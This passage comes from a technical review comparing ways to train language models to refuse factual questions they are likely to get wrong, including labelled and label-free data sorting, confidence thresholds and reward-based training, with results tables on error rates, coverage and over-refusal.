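The researchers tested their explanation by training Qwen3-8B on different quarters of the data. Training on the quarter farthest from the boundary gave a reliability of 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.6 for a quarter from the middle and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. This order fits their explanation, but the differences are small. For the 10% of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, little better than guessing. Even so, the model trained on the nearest quarter scored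 less than two points below R-Tuning.

R-Tuning-01, a simpler way to remove borderline questions, did nearly as well as GeoDe. It samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ. GeoDe scored 77.6 and 61.6 with the probe at the end of the question, and 75.6 and 60.0 with the probe at the end of the answer. R-Tuning-01 needs a label for every question, but it keeps questions the model always gets wrong as examples to refuse.

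The share of refusals in the training set also matters, not just which questions get them. In another experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share whose target was an answer. As that share rose, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Selecting the farthest quarter can change this share, so some of GeoDe's advantage may come from a different number of refusals.

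### The labels that remain

GeoDe reduces the number of labels needed for sorting from about 87,600 to 10,000. It still uses reference answers as targets for questions the probe marks as known. A developer could use the model's own answers instead, but the researchers did not test this.

The researchers attribute Probe-Tuning to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, but that paper's method filters individual claims in long answers instead of sorting whole questions. To label the probe's training data, another model, rather than a person, compared each claim with a Wikipedia article.

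With the original method, how often a model refused depended heavily on the subject. After training on biographies, Mistral 7B refused 29% of requests for new biographies, 2.5% of those for plots and none of those about medical terms. After training on plots, it refused 32% of requests for plots and 45% of those for biographies. It did not learn one fixed level of caution for all subjects. The researchers did not measure how many of these refusals were unnecessary.

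### Whether wrong labels cause over-refusal

*Purging the Gray Zone* argues that correctness is a noisy measure of what a model knows. A model can guess the right answer by luck, which puts an unknown question among the known ones and encourages the model to answer. It can also give the right answer in a form that the marking rule rejects. Only this second error leads directly to over-refusal, because it puts a known question among the unknown ones and trains the model to refuse it.

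Training data may often mark a question as unknown when the model can answer it. CRaFT and GeoDe both tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA. GeoDe used another model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and counted 66% as correct. CRaFT sampled answers at a high temperature and required an exact match with the reference, and the model reached a correctness of at least 0.5 on only 52% of the questions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the way answers are sampled and marked could therefore decide whether the model is trained to answer or to say "I don't know" for about one question in seven.

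Sometimes the reference answer is at fault. In one of the GeoDe researchers' examples of a hallucination, the model was asked where Latin originated and answered "River Tiber", but the reference answer is "Italic languages". The passage supplied with the question places the origins of Latin around the River Tiber, so the model's answer arguably fits a "where" question better than the reference does. The researchers also found SciQ questions with several valid answers but only one in the dataset.

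If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a developer who checks only one of its answers has a 30% chance of assigning a refusal to that question, even with perfect marking.

Bad labels are unlikely to be the main cause, however. R-Tuning-01 keeps a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, which removes most lucky guesses and occasional failures, but it improved on R-Tuning by only about 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on NQ. Label-free methods also lead to over-refusal. In An and Xu's tests, models trained on data sorted by semantic entropy lost at least half of their correct answers on new kinds of question. Cleaner labels would help, but a developer would still have to decide how many refusals to include and what to do with questions that the model gets right only sometimes.

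### Refusals caused by irrelevant documents

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. The model should then answer if it already knows the answer or can find it in the documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant documents can make a model refuse questions it would otherwise get right.

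The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese questions with no passages, with ten irrelevant passages, and with one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question so that the model could not easily dismiss them. They also compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which puts passages into the training prompts. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the target was the reference answer if the model knew it and a refusal if it didn't. A mixed version added examples with relevant passages, for which the target was always the reference answer.

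The table covers only the questions that the starting model could answer, about 150. Each cell gives the percentages answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused. Zhou and colleagues report the wrong and refused percentages, and the correct percentage is the remainder.

| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant passages | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 / 21.7 / 0.0 | 14.5 / 50.0 / 35.5 | 98.7 / 1.3 / 0.0 |
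| R-Tuning | 55.9 / 33.6 / 10.5 | 13.8 / 18.4 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 3.3 / 6.6 |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 71.1 / 25.0 / 3.9 | 57.2 / 15.8 / 27.0 | 79.6 / 3.3 / 17.1 |
| In-context, mixed | 70.4 / 29.6 / 0.0 | 68.4 / 29.6 / 2.0 | 94.7 / 5.3 / 0.0 |

When the model was given ten irrelevant passages, R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal, from 35.5% to 67.8%. Correct answers hardly changed, because the passages had already distracted the model from what it knew, and the extra refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. The loss without documents is more worrying, because R-Tuning lowered correct answers on known questions by 22 points, and more than half of that loss came from new wrong answers.

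Training with irrelevant passages was much better at keeping the model's knowledge available, but it also taught the model to neglect useful passages. When one passage was relevant, the model trained only with irrelevant ones refused 17.1% of the questions it could answer before training. Its share of correct answers across all test questions fell from 86% before training to about 64%. The model trained with both kinds of passages avoided most of this loss, but it almost never refused, even when it couldn't answer from memory and no passage contained the answer.

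GeoDe also made the model refuse more questions when it was given documents. When the supplied passage contained the answer, the starting model got 71.2% of the questions right and 28.8% wrong. After R-Tuning, it got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong. After GeoDe with the probe at the end of the question, it got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong. Per hundred questions, GeoDe gave 9.5 fewer correct answers than R-Tuning but only 2.6 fewer wrong ones.

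Zhou and colleagues reduced unnecessary refusals by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. If the model was confident without them, it could ignore them and answer from its own knowledge. It considered refusing only when neither its knowledge nor the documents seemed to support an answer. When a model trained with irrelevant documents was given ten irrelevant documents, this method lowered over-refusal to 17.6%, from 46.2% with a single uncertainty threshold. Wrong answers to known questions also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%. The method has to sample answers both with and without the documents, and the researchers used labelled questions to set its thresholds.

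## Label-free and labelled data compared at equal coverage

In most of the comparisons so far, the models could refuse different numbers of questions. CoKE's training data probably contained fewer refusals than the data for the labelled method it was compared with, and Tjandra and colleagues gave their label-free methods an adjustable threshold but not their labelled one. A model may therefore score higher because of how often it refuses rather than how well the developer sorted the questions.

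### Why coverage has to be equal

A model that refuses more questions is left answering easier ones, so its accuracy on answered questions rises even if it has become no better at recognising what it knows. Suppose a model ranks ten answers from most to least confident, and they are, in order: right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Its error rate is 0% if it gives only the first three answers, 17% if it gives the first six, and 40% if it gives all ten.

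A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate, called risk, against coverage. The area under the curve summarises the ranking across all levels of coverage, and a smaller area is better. A model that refuses at random has a flat curve, because refusing more does not change its error rate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives far more correct ones, but this doesn't show which is better at choosing what to refuse, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures both models' error rates at the same coverage.

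### One recipe with and without labels

Asaria and colleagues attempted this comparison in August 2026. Their label-free recipe has four steps:

1. The starting model answers each training question once, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. The confidence score is the average log-probability of the m tokens in the answer: s = (1/m) Σ log p(tᵢ | question, earlier tokens).
3. The lowest-scoring questions get "I'm not sure" as their target, and the rest keep the model's own answer.
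4. The researchers fine-tune a small set of added parameters on these targets.

For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95, the score is (−0.11 − 0.69 − 0.05) / 3, or about −0.28. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.75, while CoKE's minimum is 0.50, so one improbable token affects this score less than it affects CoKE's.

The labelled version is built the same way, except that a question gets a refusal if the model's answer does not match the reference answer or an accepted alternative. Known questions keep the model's own answer in both versions. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of labelling better than the one between CoKE and IDK-FT, which differed in several other ways.

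The researchers used three Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had 700 questions for development and 700 for testing. Each set contained 300 questions from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, and no person or thing appeared in both sets. Gemma 2 27B, which belongs to neither model family, judged the test answers. The researchers then set the label-free threshold for each model so that its coverage was close to that of its labelled counterpart.

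The first five columns of figures in the table are theirs. The last two follow from the others, assuming that the untrained models answered every question. All figures are percentages.

| Starting model | Error rate before training | Error rate with labels | Error rate without labels | Coverage without labels | Error rate after ordinary fine-tuning | Correct, of all questions: before | Correct, of all questions: without labels |
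|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 19 | 74.0 | 29.3 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 28 | 55.3 | 40.6 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 38 | 46.1 | 55.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 8 | 75.0 | 24.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 9 | 66.1 | 34.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19 | 58.0 | 42.1 | 15.6 |

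Labelled data gave a lower error rate than label-free data for Llama-3.1-8B (14.9% against 16.4%). Label-free data gave the lower rate for the other five models, by 1.5 to 4.0 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with no refusals, changed the error rate by no more than about four points.

Asaria and colleagues also ran an up-weighting control, which gave the answers to low-confidence questions more weight in training instead of replacing them with refusals. The model still answered nearly everything, and its error rate did not fall, so extra practice on difficult questions does not explain the improvement. However, they ran this control on only 250 questions, marked the answers by matching text, and don't say whether the extra weight went to the reference answers or the model's own. If it went to the model's own answers, the control could not have taught the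 model any facts it lacked.

### What the failure to find a difference means

For each model, the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped, so Asaria and colleagues detected no difference. They calculated the intervals by drawing 700 test questions at random with replacement, 1,000 times, and recalculating the error rate each time.

The test could miss a sizeable difference between the methods, so this result does not prove that they are equal. At 8% coverage, Qwen3-1.7B answered only about 56 of the 700 questions. If the labelled model answered the same number, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 17 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, with about 266 answers each, it would be about six points, so the label-free version of Llama could be nearly eight points worse than the labelled one or nearly five points better. These estimates treat the two sets of answers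 as independent, so comparing the methods question by question could be more precise.

To show that the methods are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then show that the true difference is smaller. Asaria and colleagues suggest this test as a next step. Their intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because they trained each version only once.

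Coverage was not really equal either. The models trained with labels answered between about 15% and 50% of the questions, and those trained without labels answered between 8% and 38%. For the two smallest Qwen models, coverage was therefore at least six or seven percentage points lower without labels, which should lower their error rates. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap favours the label-free method, but call it small.

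The gap could matter a good deal for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper doesn't specify which labelled model reached 50%, but if it was the labelled Llama-3.1-8B, that model answered about 43% of all questions correctly, compared with 32% for the label-free version, and had a slightly lower error rate.

The method trained on labelled data had another disadvantage: its training labels came from text matching, which can reject a correct answer with unusual wording, whereas a language model graded the test answers. Better labels might have improved its results. The comparison is good evidence that token probabilities can replace easily produced but imperfect labels for short factual questions, but weaker evidence that labels add nothing.

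### What the lower error rate costs

After label-free training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions and got 83.6% of those right. Correct answers fell from 55.5 to about 32 per hundred questions, and wrong answers fell from 44.5 to 6.2. The model therefore avoided about 1.6 wrong answers for each correct one it lost.

The training targets contained no new facts, so the starting model could probably give most of the lost answers. If it could give all of them, it lost 43% of what it could answer before training. The same calculation gives a loss of 76% for Qwen3-1.7B and 78% for Qwen3-4B.

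These losses are partly due to how the models were compared. The labelled models refused heavily, and the researchers lowered the label-free models' coverage to match. A developer could choose a higher coverage and keep more correct answers, but the table doesn't show whether labels would help more at that coverage. Asaria and colleagues report the area under the risk-coverage curve only for the label-free score, where it was 7% to 28% lower than for a model that refuses at random.

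### Comparisons that isolate the confidence score

Some studies compare labelled and label-free scores without using either to build refusal data. They show how much labels improve the ranking of questions, although a trained model may not reproduce that ranking.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues withheld a model's least confident answers until the model reached a chosen coverage. They ranked the answers either by semantic entropy, which needs no labels, or with a probe trained on thousands of labelled answers. They tested both methods with three models on three question sets. At the same coverage as their R-Tuning models, the average error rate was 23.6% with semantic entropy and 24.8% with the probe. Semantic entropy had the lower error rate in six of the nine combinations of model and question set, the probe had the lower rate in two, and they tied in one. At four other sets of coverage levels,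 semantic entropy's average error rate was also lower, by at most 1.5 points.

The order reversed after the researchers trained the models to answer more accurately. The probe, retrained on the new models, had an average error rate 1.1 to 3.0 points lower. Accuracy training can weaken the model's own uncertainty signals, and labels make it possible to adjust.

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), Ni, Bi and colleagues measured how much a small number of labels adds to a label-free score. Their method, EliCal, first trains the model on about 560,000 unlabelled questions to predict, from the question alone, how many of 20 sampled answers will agree with its main answer. It then trains the model on a smaller labelled set to predict what share of its answers will be correct.

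The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC measures the whole ranking, so this comparison needs no fixed coverage. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require combining several facts. The training data included every dataset in the table except PopQA.

| Test questions | Agreement only, no labels | 1,000 labels only | Agreement, then 1,000 labels | Agreement, then 560,000 labels |
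|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| NQ | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ParaRel | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| PopQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

How much labels help depends heavily on the questions. On TriviaQA, the model trained without labels did nearly as well as the one trained with 560,000 labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, agreement was barely better than guessing, and 1,000 labels raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.82. A developer who tested a label-free method only on TriviaQA would overestimate how well it works.

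Labels helped considerably on PopQA, which supplied more than half of Asaria and colleagues' questions. Their labelled models may not have shown this benefit because they had only 700 labelled questions and no earlier training on agreement. Ni and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can benefit from using both kinds of data, since combining agreement with 1,000 labels beat either alone on all six datasets. A model trained only on labels, 560,000 of them, also generalised less well to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU than one that had first learned to predict agreement.

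Labels made a larger difference in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026). They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its proposed answers was true and used the probabilities of "True" and "False" as a confidence score. They also trained a selector on 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions to make the same judgement. Both methods filtered the same answers, showing one only if its estimated chance of being correct exceeded 65% or, in a stricter test, 85%.

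Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Because coverage rose, answering fewer questions cannot explain the lower error rate. Correct answers rose from about 16 to 26 per hundred questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5.

The original score was not entirely label-free, because the researchers used 500 labelled questions to convert it to a probability. It also differs from semantic entropy, so labels may have had more room to improve it. On new data from NQ, the selector did better than the original score, but under the researchers' scoring rule it still did worse than refusing every question.

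Terven and colleagues also used a more suitable statistical test than checking whether two intervals overlap. They resampled questions and training runs together, compared both methods on the same questions in each resample, and widened the intervals to account for five comparisons. The same procedure would show more clearly how Asaria and colleagues' two recipes compare.

### Confidently wrong answers

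Like disagreement, token probability misses confidently wrong answers because a model can give a false answer the same high probability as a true one, in which case no threshold can separate them.

Asaria and colleagues' label-free recipe keeps confident errors as training targets, while the labelled version replaces them with refusals. This difference matters more once a model already refuses when it is unsure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that the remaining errors are then mostly confident ones, which uncertainty scores are least able to detect.

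A model can make a confident error even when it has learned the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy to questions that the model can answer correctly in other circumstances. *HACK* (2025) finds that these errors form a consistent group rather than random noise. Checking a single answer against the label would mark such a question as unknown and teach the model to refuse it, although a different prompt might have produced the right answer.

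Tan and colleagues tested what labels add when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They compared three label-free scores with a probe trained on the model's hidden states with labelled answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Labels for training | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|---|
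| Token probability | No | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | No | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | Yes | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | Yes | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model's hidden states | Yes | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

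Labels help mostly with errors that the model repeats across samples, because semantic entropy already detects errors that vary well. The probe can find patterns in the hidden states that go with being wrong, even when the output looks certain, but these patterns carry over only partly to another dataset. Tan and colleagues also made the probe's task easier than it would be in practice by training and testing it separately on each type of error.

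Better detection of errors does not guarantee better refusals. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a model trained directly on errors that drew on its stored knowledge still refused only a third of new errors of that kind. Asaria and colleagues' labelled models may have had the same difficulty. Labels identified the confident errors in their training data, but at test time the models had to recognise new ones without labels. This would help explain why their error rates were so close to the label-free models'.

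### Thresholds chosen with labels

A label-free score still needs a cut-off. Asaria and colleagues set theirs to match the labelled method's coverage, a figure that a developer without labels would not have.

Tjandra and colleagues chose their thresholds on 500 labelled questions from each dataset and reported in-domain results on the same questions. Picking the best of nine results on a set of questions tends to overstate how well the winner would do on new ones. R-Tuning had no threshold to choose, so this favours both label-free methods in the in-domain comparison, but not in the out-of-domain one. The researchers retrained each chosen model with three random seeds, which reduces the effect of a lucky run but not of choosing a threshold that happens to suit those questions.

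Ni and colleagues also used labels to turn their confidence score into a decision. For each test set, they chose the cut-off on a random 20% of the questions and measured the result on the other 80%. This doesn't affect the AUROC figures, but it means the decisions relied on labels even when the model had learned its confidence without them.

Fixed percentages, such as those in R-Tuning-U and CoKE, avoid labels altogether, but they don't tell the developer what the error rate will be.

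Checking the error rate at a chosen cut-off takes far fewer labels than sorting a large training set. If about 16% of a model's answers are wrong, a random sample of roughly 200 answered questions is enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. To estimate over-refusal, the developer would also need labels for a sample of the refused questions, along with the starting model's answers to them.

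## Training on refusals compared with thresholds and rewards

A developer who can score a model's uncertainty can let it answer every question and then withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold, without training the model to refuse. Building refusal data is worthwhile only if the trained model refuses more accurately than this filter or costs less to run. Another option that needs no refusal dataset is reinforcement learning that gives a higher reward for refusing than for answering wrongly.

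### Filtering by agreement among ten answers

Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U, their label-free variant, with a filter called Vanilla-C. For Vanilla-C, they fine-tuned the same starting models on the reference answers alone, then asked each test question ten times. The most common answer became the reply, and its share of the ten was the confidence. For example, if seven of the ten answers were "Bulgaria", the confidence was 0.7.

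R-Tuning-U had higher average precision than Vanilla-C in all twelve combinations of model and test set. Its lead ranged from 0.4 to 16.4 points and was largest for LLaMA-7B on in-domain MMLU (64.7 against 48.3). Zhang and colleagues found this surprising, because Vanilla-C measures disagreement on the test question itself, while R-Tuning-U has to predict that disagreement from training on other questions.

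The R-Tuning paper suggests that learning to finish with "sure" or "unsure" changes the model's hidden states so that they include information about confidence, which may help the model answer easier questions. The paper did not examine the hidden states, but it reports that R-Tuning-U was more accurate than Vanilla-C in ten of the eleven combinations with figures for both.

R-Tuning-U was also better calibrated, meaning that its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

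ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and gives 40 with an average confidence of 0.5 and gets 24 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. R-Tuning-U's error was 0.02 to 0.21 and Vanilla-C's was 0.20 to 0.29. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful filter, however. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

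### What else differed between the two

Vanilla-C's confidence has at most ten possible values, so many answers tie, whereas R-Tuning-U combines the probability of its answer with the probability of "sure". R-Tuning-U's two largest leads in average precision also came where its accuracy was more than seven points higher, so part of each lead reflects better answers.

Agreement among ten answers was also a fairly weak filter. Zhang and colleagues separately scored the ordinarily fine-tuned models by their confidence in a single answer. The table shows the average precision, in per cent, of this method and the others. One of the others, Vanilla-U, keeps Vanilla-C's answers but ranks them by the probability of "sure" from the R-Tuning-U model.

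| Starting model | Test questions | R-Tuning-U | Ordinary fine-tuning, one answer | Vanilla-C | Vanilla-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ParaRel, in-domain | 94.4 | 93.3 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| | ParaRel, out-of-domain | 76.4 | 78.1 | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| | MMLU, in-domain | 64.7 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| | MMLU, out-of-domain | 67.7 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | ParaRel, in-domain | 95.4 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 79.7 |
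| | ParaRel, out-of-domain | 80.9 | 64.1 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| | MMLU, in-domain | 66.0 | 51.9 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| | MMLU, out-of-domain | 72.7 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 64.3 |

With OpenLLaMA-3B included, confidence in a single answer beat Vanilla-C in eight of twelve combinations, using a tenth of the computation. R-Tuning-U still beat single-answer confidence in ten of the twelve, but by less than 1.5 points on in-domain ParaRel.

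Vanilla-U did worse than Vanilla-C in ten of twelve comparisons. For LLaMA-7B on out-of-domain MMLU, Vanilla-U's score equals the accuracy of the answers, as it would with a random ranking. The learned verdict is therefore poor at predicting whether another model's answers are correct. R-Tuning-U's scores may depend heavily on the answer probability in its confidence measure.

### CoKE against probability thresholds

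Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing CoKE against filters that use the same token probabilities it learns from. They filtered the starting models' answers by the lowest token probability, the first token's probability or the product of all the token probabilities. Unlike CoKE, the filters used labels, because the researchers set each threshold to maximise the combined score on labelled training questions.

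| Starting model | Test questions | Lowest-token threshold | Best of the three thresholds | CoKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | TriviaQA, in-domain | 74.0 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| | NQ | 62.4 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| | PopQA | 73.5 | 74.4 | 77.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | TriviaQA, in-domain | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| | NQ | 65.8 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| | PopQA | 70.9 | 72.1 | 76.4 |

Chen and colleagues attribute CoKE's lead on NQ and PopQA to thresholds that don't transfer well between datasets. A developer could fix that by resetting the threshold with some labels from the new dataset. On NQ, for example, the 7B model's product threshold kept only 39.8% of the known answers, and a looser threshold might have matched CoKE.

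However, a better threshold cannot explain all of CoKE's lead. On all three 7B tests, CoKE scored higher than the first-token filter on both known and unknown questions (56.0 and 84.2 against 51.5 and 79.1 on NQ). Moving a threshold raises one score only by lowering the other, so no first-token threshold could have matched CoKE. The trained model also refused more out-of-domain questions than in-domain ones at the same confidence, which suggests that it learned to use more than the token probabilities.

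The 13B results are harder to interpret because the lowest-token threshold may have been a poor choice. It let through more than half of the wrong answers on TriviaQA, the dataset used to set it.

### Rewarding refusals

Wei and colleagues train models to refuse with a method called TruthRL. The model writes several responses to each training question, and a correct answer earns +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training procedure, GRPO, then compares each response with the others in its group:

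advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If one response is a refusal and another is wrong, the refusal gets the higher reward, so the model moves towards refusing. If a third response is correct, the model moves towards that answer instead. Developers don't have to sort the questions in advance, but they need a reference answer for every training question to calculate the rewards.

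More generally, if a refusal earns r and the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p > (1 + r) / 2.

With r = 0, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With r = 0.5, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

*KARL* changes the reward for refusing according to what the model can currently do. A refusal earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. The reward follows the model's knowledge as training changes it, which a dataset sorted once cannot do. But it penalises refusing a question that the model answers correctly only by luck.

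*KARL* trains the model in two stages. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, which can push the model into refusing nearly everything. The first stage therefore uses a simpler reward for part of the data, giving 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, so groups in that part with no correct answers have no effect. The second stage uses the changing reward for all the data.

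The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B, trained on NQ, answered correctly, followed by the percentage it answered wrongly. R-Tuning here means replacement.

| Training | NQ, in-domain | TriviaQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 43.9 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 6.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 34.0 |
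| TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 |
| *KARL* | 42.7 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 |

TruthRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning on all three datasets. Wei and colleagues found the same with Llama on their own four datasets. TruthRL averaged 31.0% correct and 20.5% wrong, while their version of R-Tuning averaged 19.9% correct and 33.5% wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL gave nearly twice as many correct answers as R-Tuning but slightly more wrong ones.

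*KARL* answered 19 more BioASQ questions per hundred correctly than TruthRL and about five more wrongly, a good trade-off for most purposes. On NQ, it answered about eight more per hundred correctly and about five more wrongly.

The model rewarded only for correct answers got 56.3% of NQ questions right, 13.6 points more than *KARL*. As with Abstain-R1, learning to refuse limited the gain in correct answers. A developer could instead use the more accurate model and withhold its least confident answers.

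### Filters and trained refusals at equal coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this approach in October 2026, calling it TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). They trained three models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They then withheld the least confident answers to match the coverage of a model trained to refuse.

They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for refusals during training. They also filtered the answers of the untrained starting models. The table gives the percentage of answered questions that were wrong, averaged over three models and three question sets. Coverage differs between the columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

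| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to refuse | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Starting model, semantic entropy filter | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Starting model, probe filter | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| TAPS, semantic entropy filter | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| TAPS, probe filter | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

Filtering the starting model's answers by semantic entropy, without labels or training, gave a lower error rate than R-Tuning in all nine combinations of model and question set. The R-Tuning model had trained on up to 10,000 reference answers.

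Some of this gap may come from how the models answered. The starting models reasoned step by step before answering, whereas R-Tuning's training targets contain only the answer and a verdict of "sure" or "unsure", which may have discouraged reasoning. The researchers also used only this verdict and ignored the confidence score behind it. They did not test a refusal model built from label-free sorting.

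TruthRL did better than filtering the starting model. To find out why, the researchers split the error rate at coverage c into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the number of answers training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of refused questions that the starting model had got wrong.

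Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it refuses 50 questions, 30 of which it had previously got wrong. Among the 50 it still answers, it corrects five wrong answers and gets two wrong that it had previously got right. Then r₀/c is 0.80, A is 3/50 = 0.06 and D is 30/50 = 0.60, so the error rate among answered questions is 0.80 − 0.06 − 0.60 = 0.14, or seven wrong answers out of 50.

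On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL refused were ones the starting model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 59.5% for average token probability. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to refuse. Its advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by 5.1 points on average.

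Adding accuracy training to a filter removed most of that advantage. In 27 comparisons across three settings of the refusal reward, TAPS with a probe had a lower error rate than TruthRL 17 times, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. This lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was about five points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. TAPS also needs labels for its accuracy training.

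Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on a smaller scale with Qwen3-14B. If a user asks for confidence τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and a refusal scores 0. At τ = 0.85, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and a correct one gains only 0.15.

The researchers trained four versions by reinforcement learning, varying how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with several values of τ, and whether the reward depended on τ. None of these changes gave a reliable improvement. On TriviaQA, the best version averaged 0.009 points per question, compared with 0.024 for filtering the original model's answers and 0.042 for their trained selector. The selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning versions on 504, so the result is weak evidence against rewards in general. They did not test R-Tuning.

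### Changing how often the model refuses

A developer can change a filter's threshold at any time, but training a model to refuse fixes its refusal rate. In principle, the developer can choose that rate by setting r, the reward for refusing. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence needed to answer from 25% to 75%. However, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine combinations.

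They also tried smaller values of the refusal reward r with Qwen2.5-7B. At r = −1, a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly everything. At r = −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising r further made little difference.

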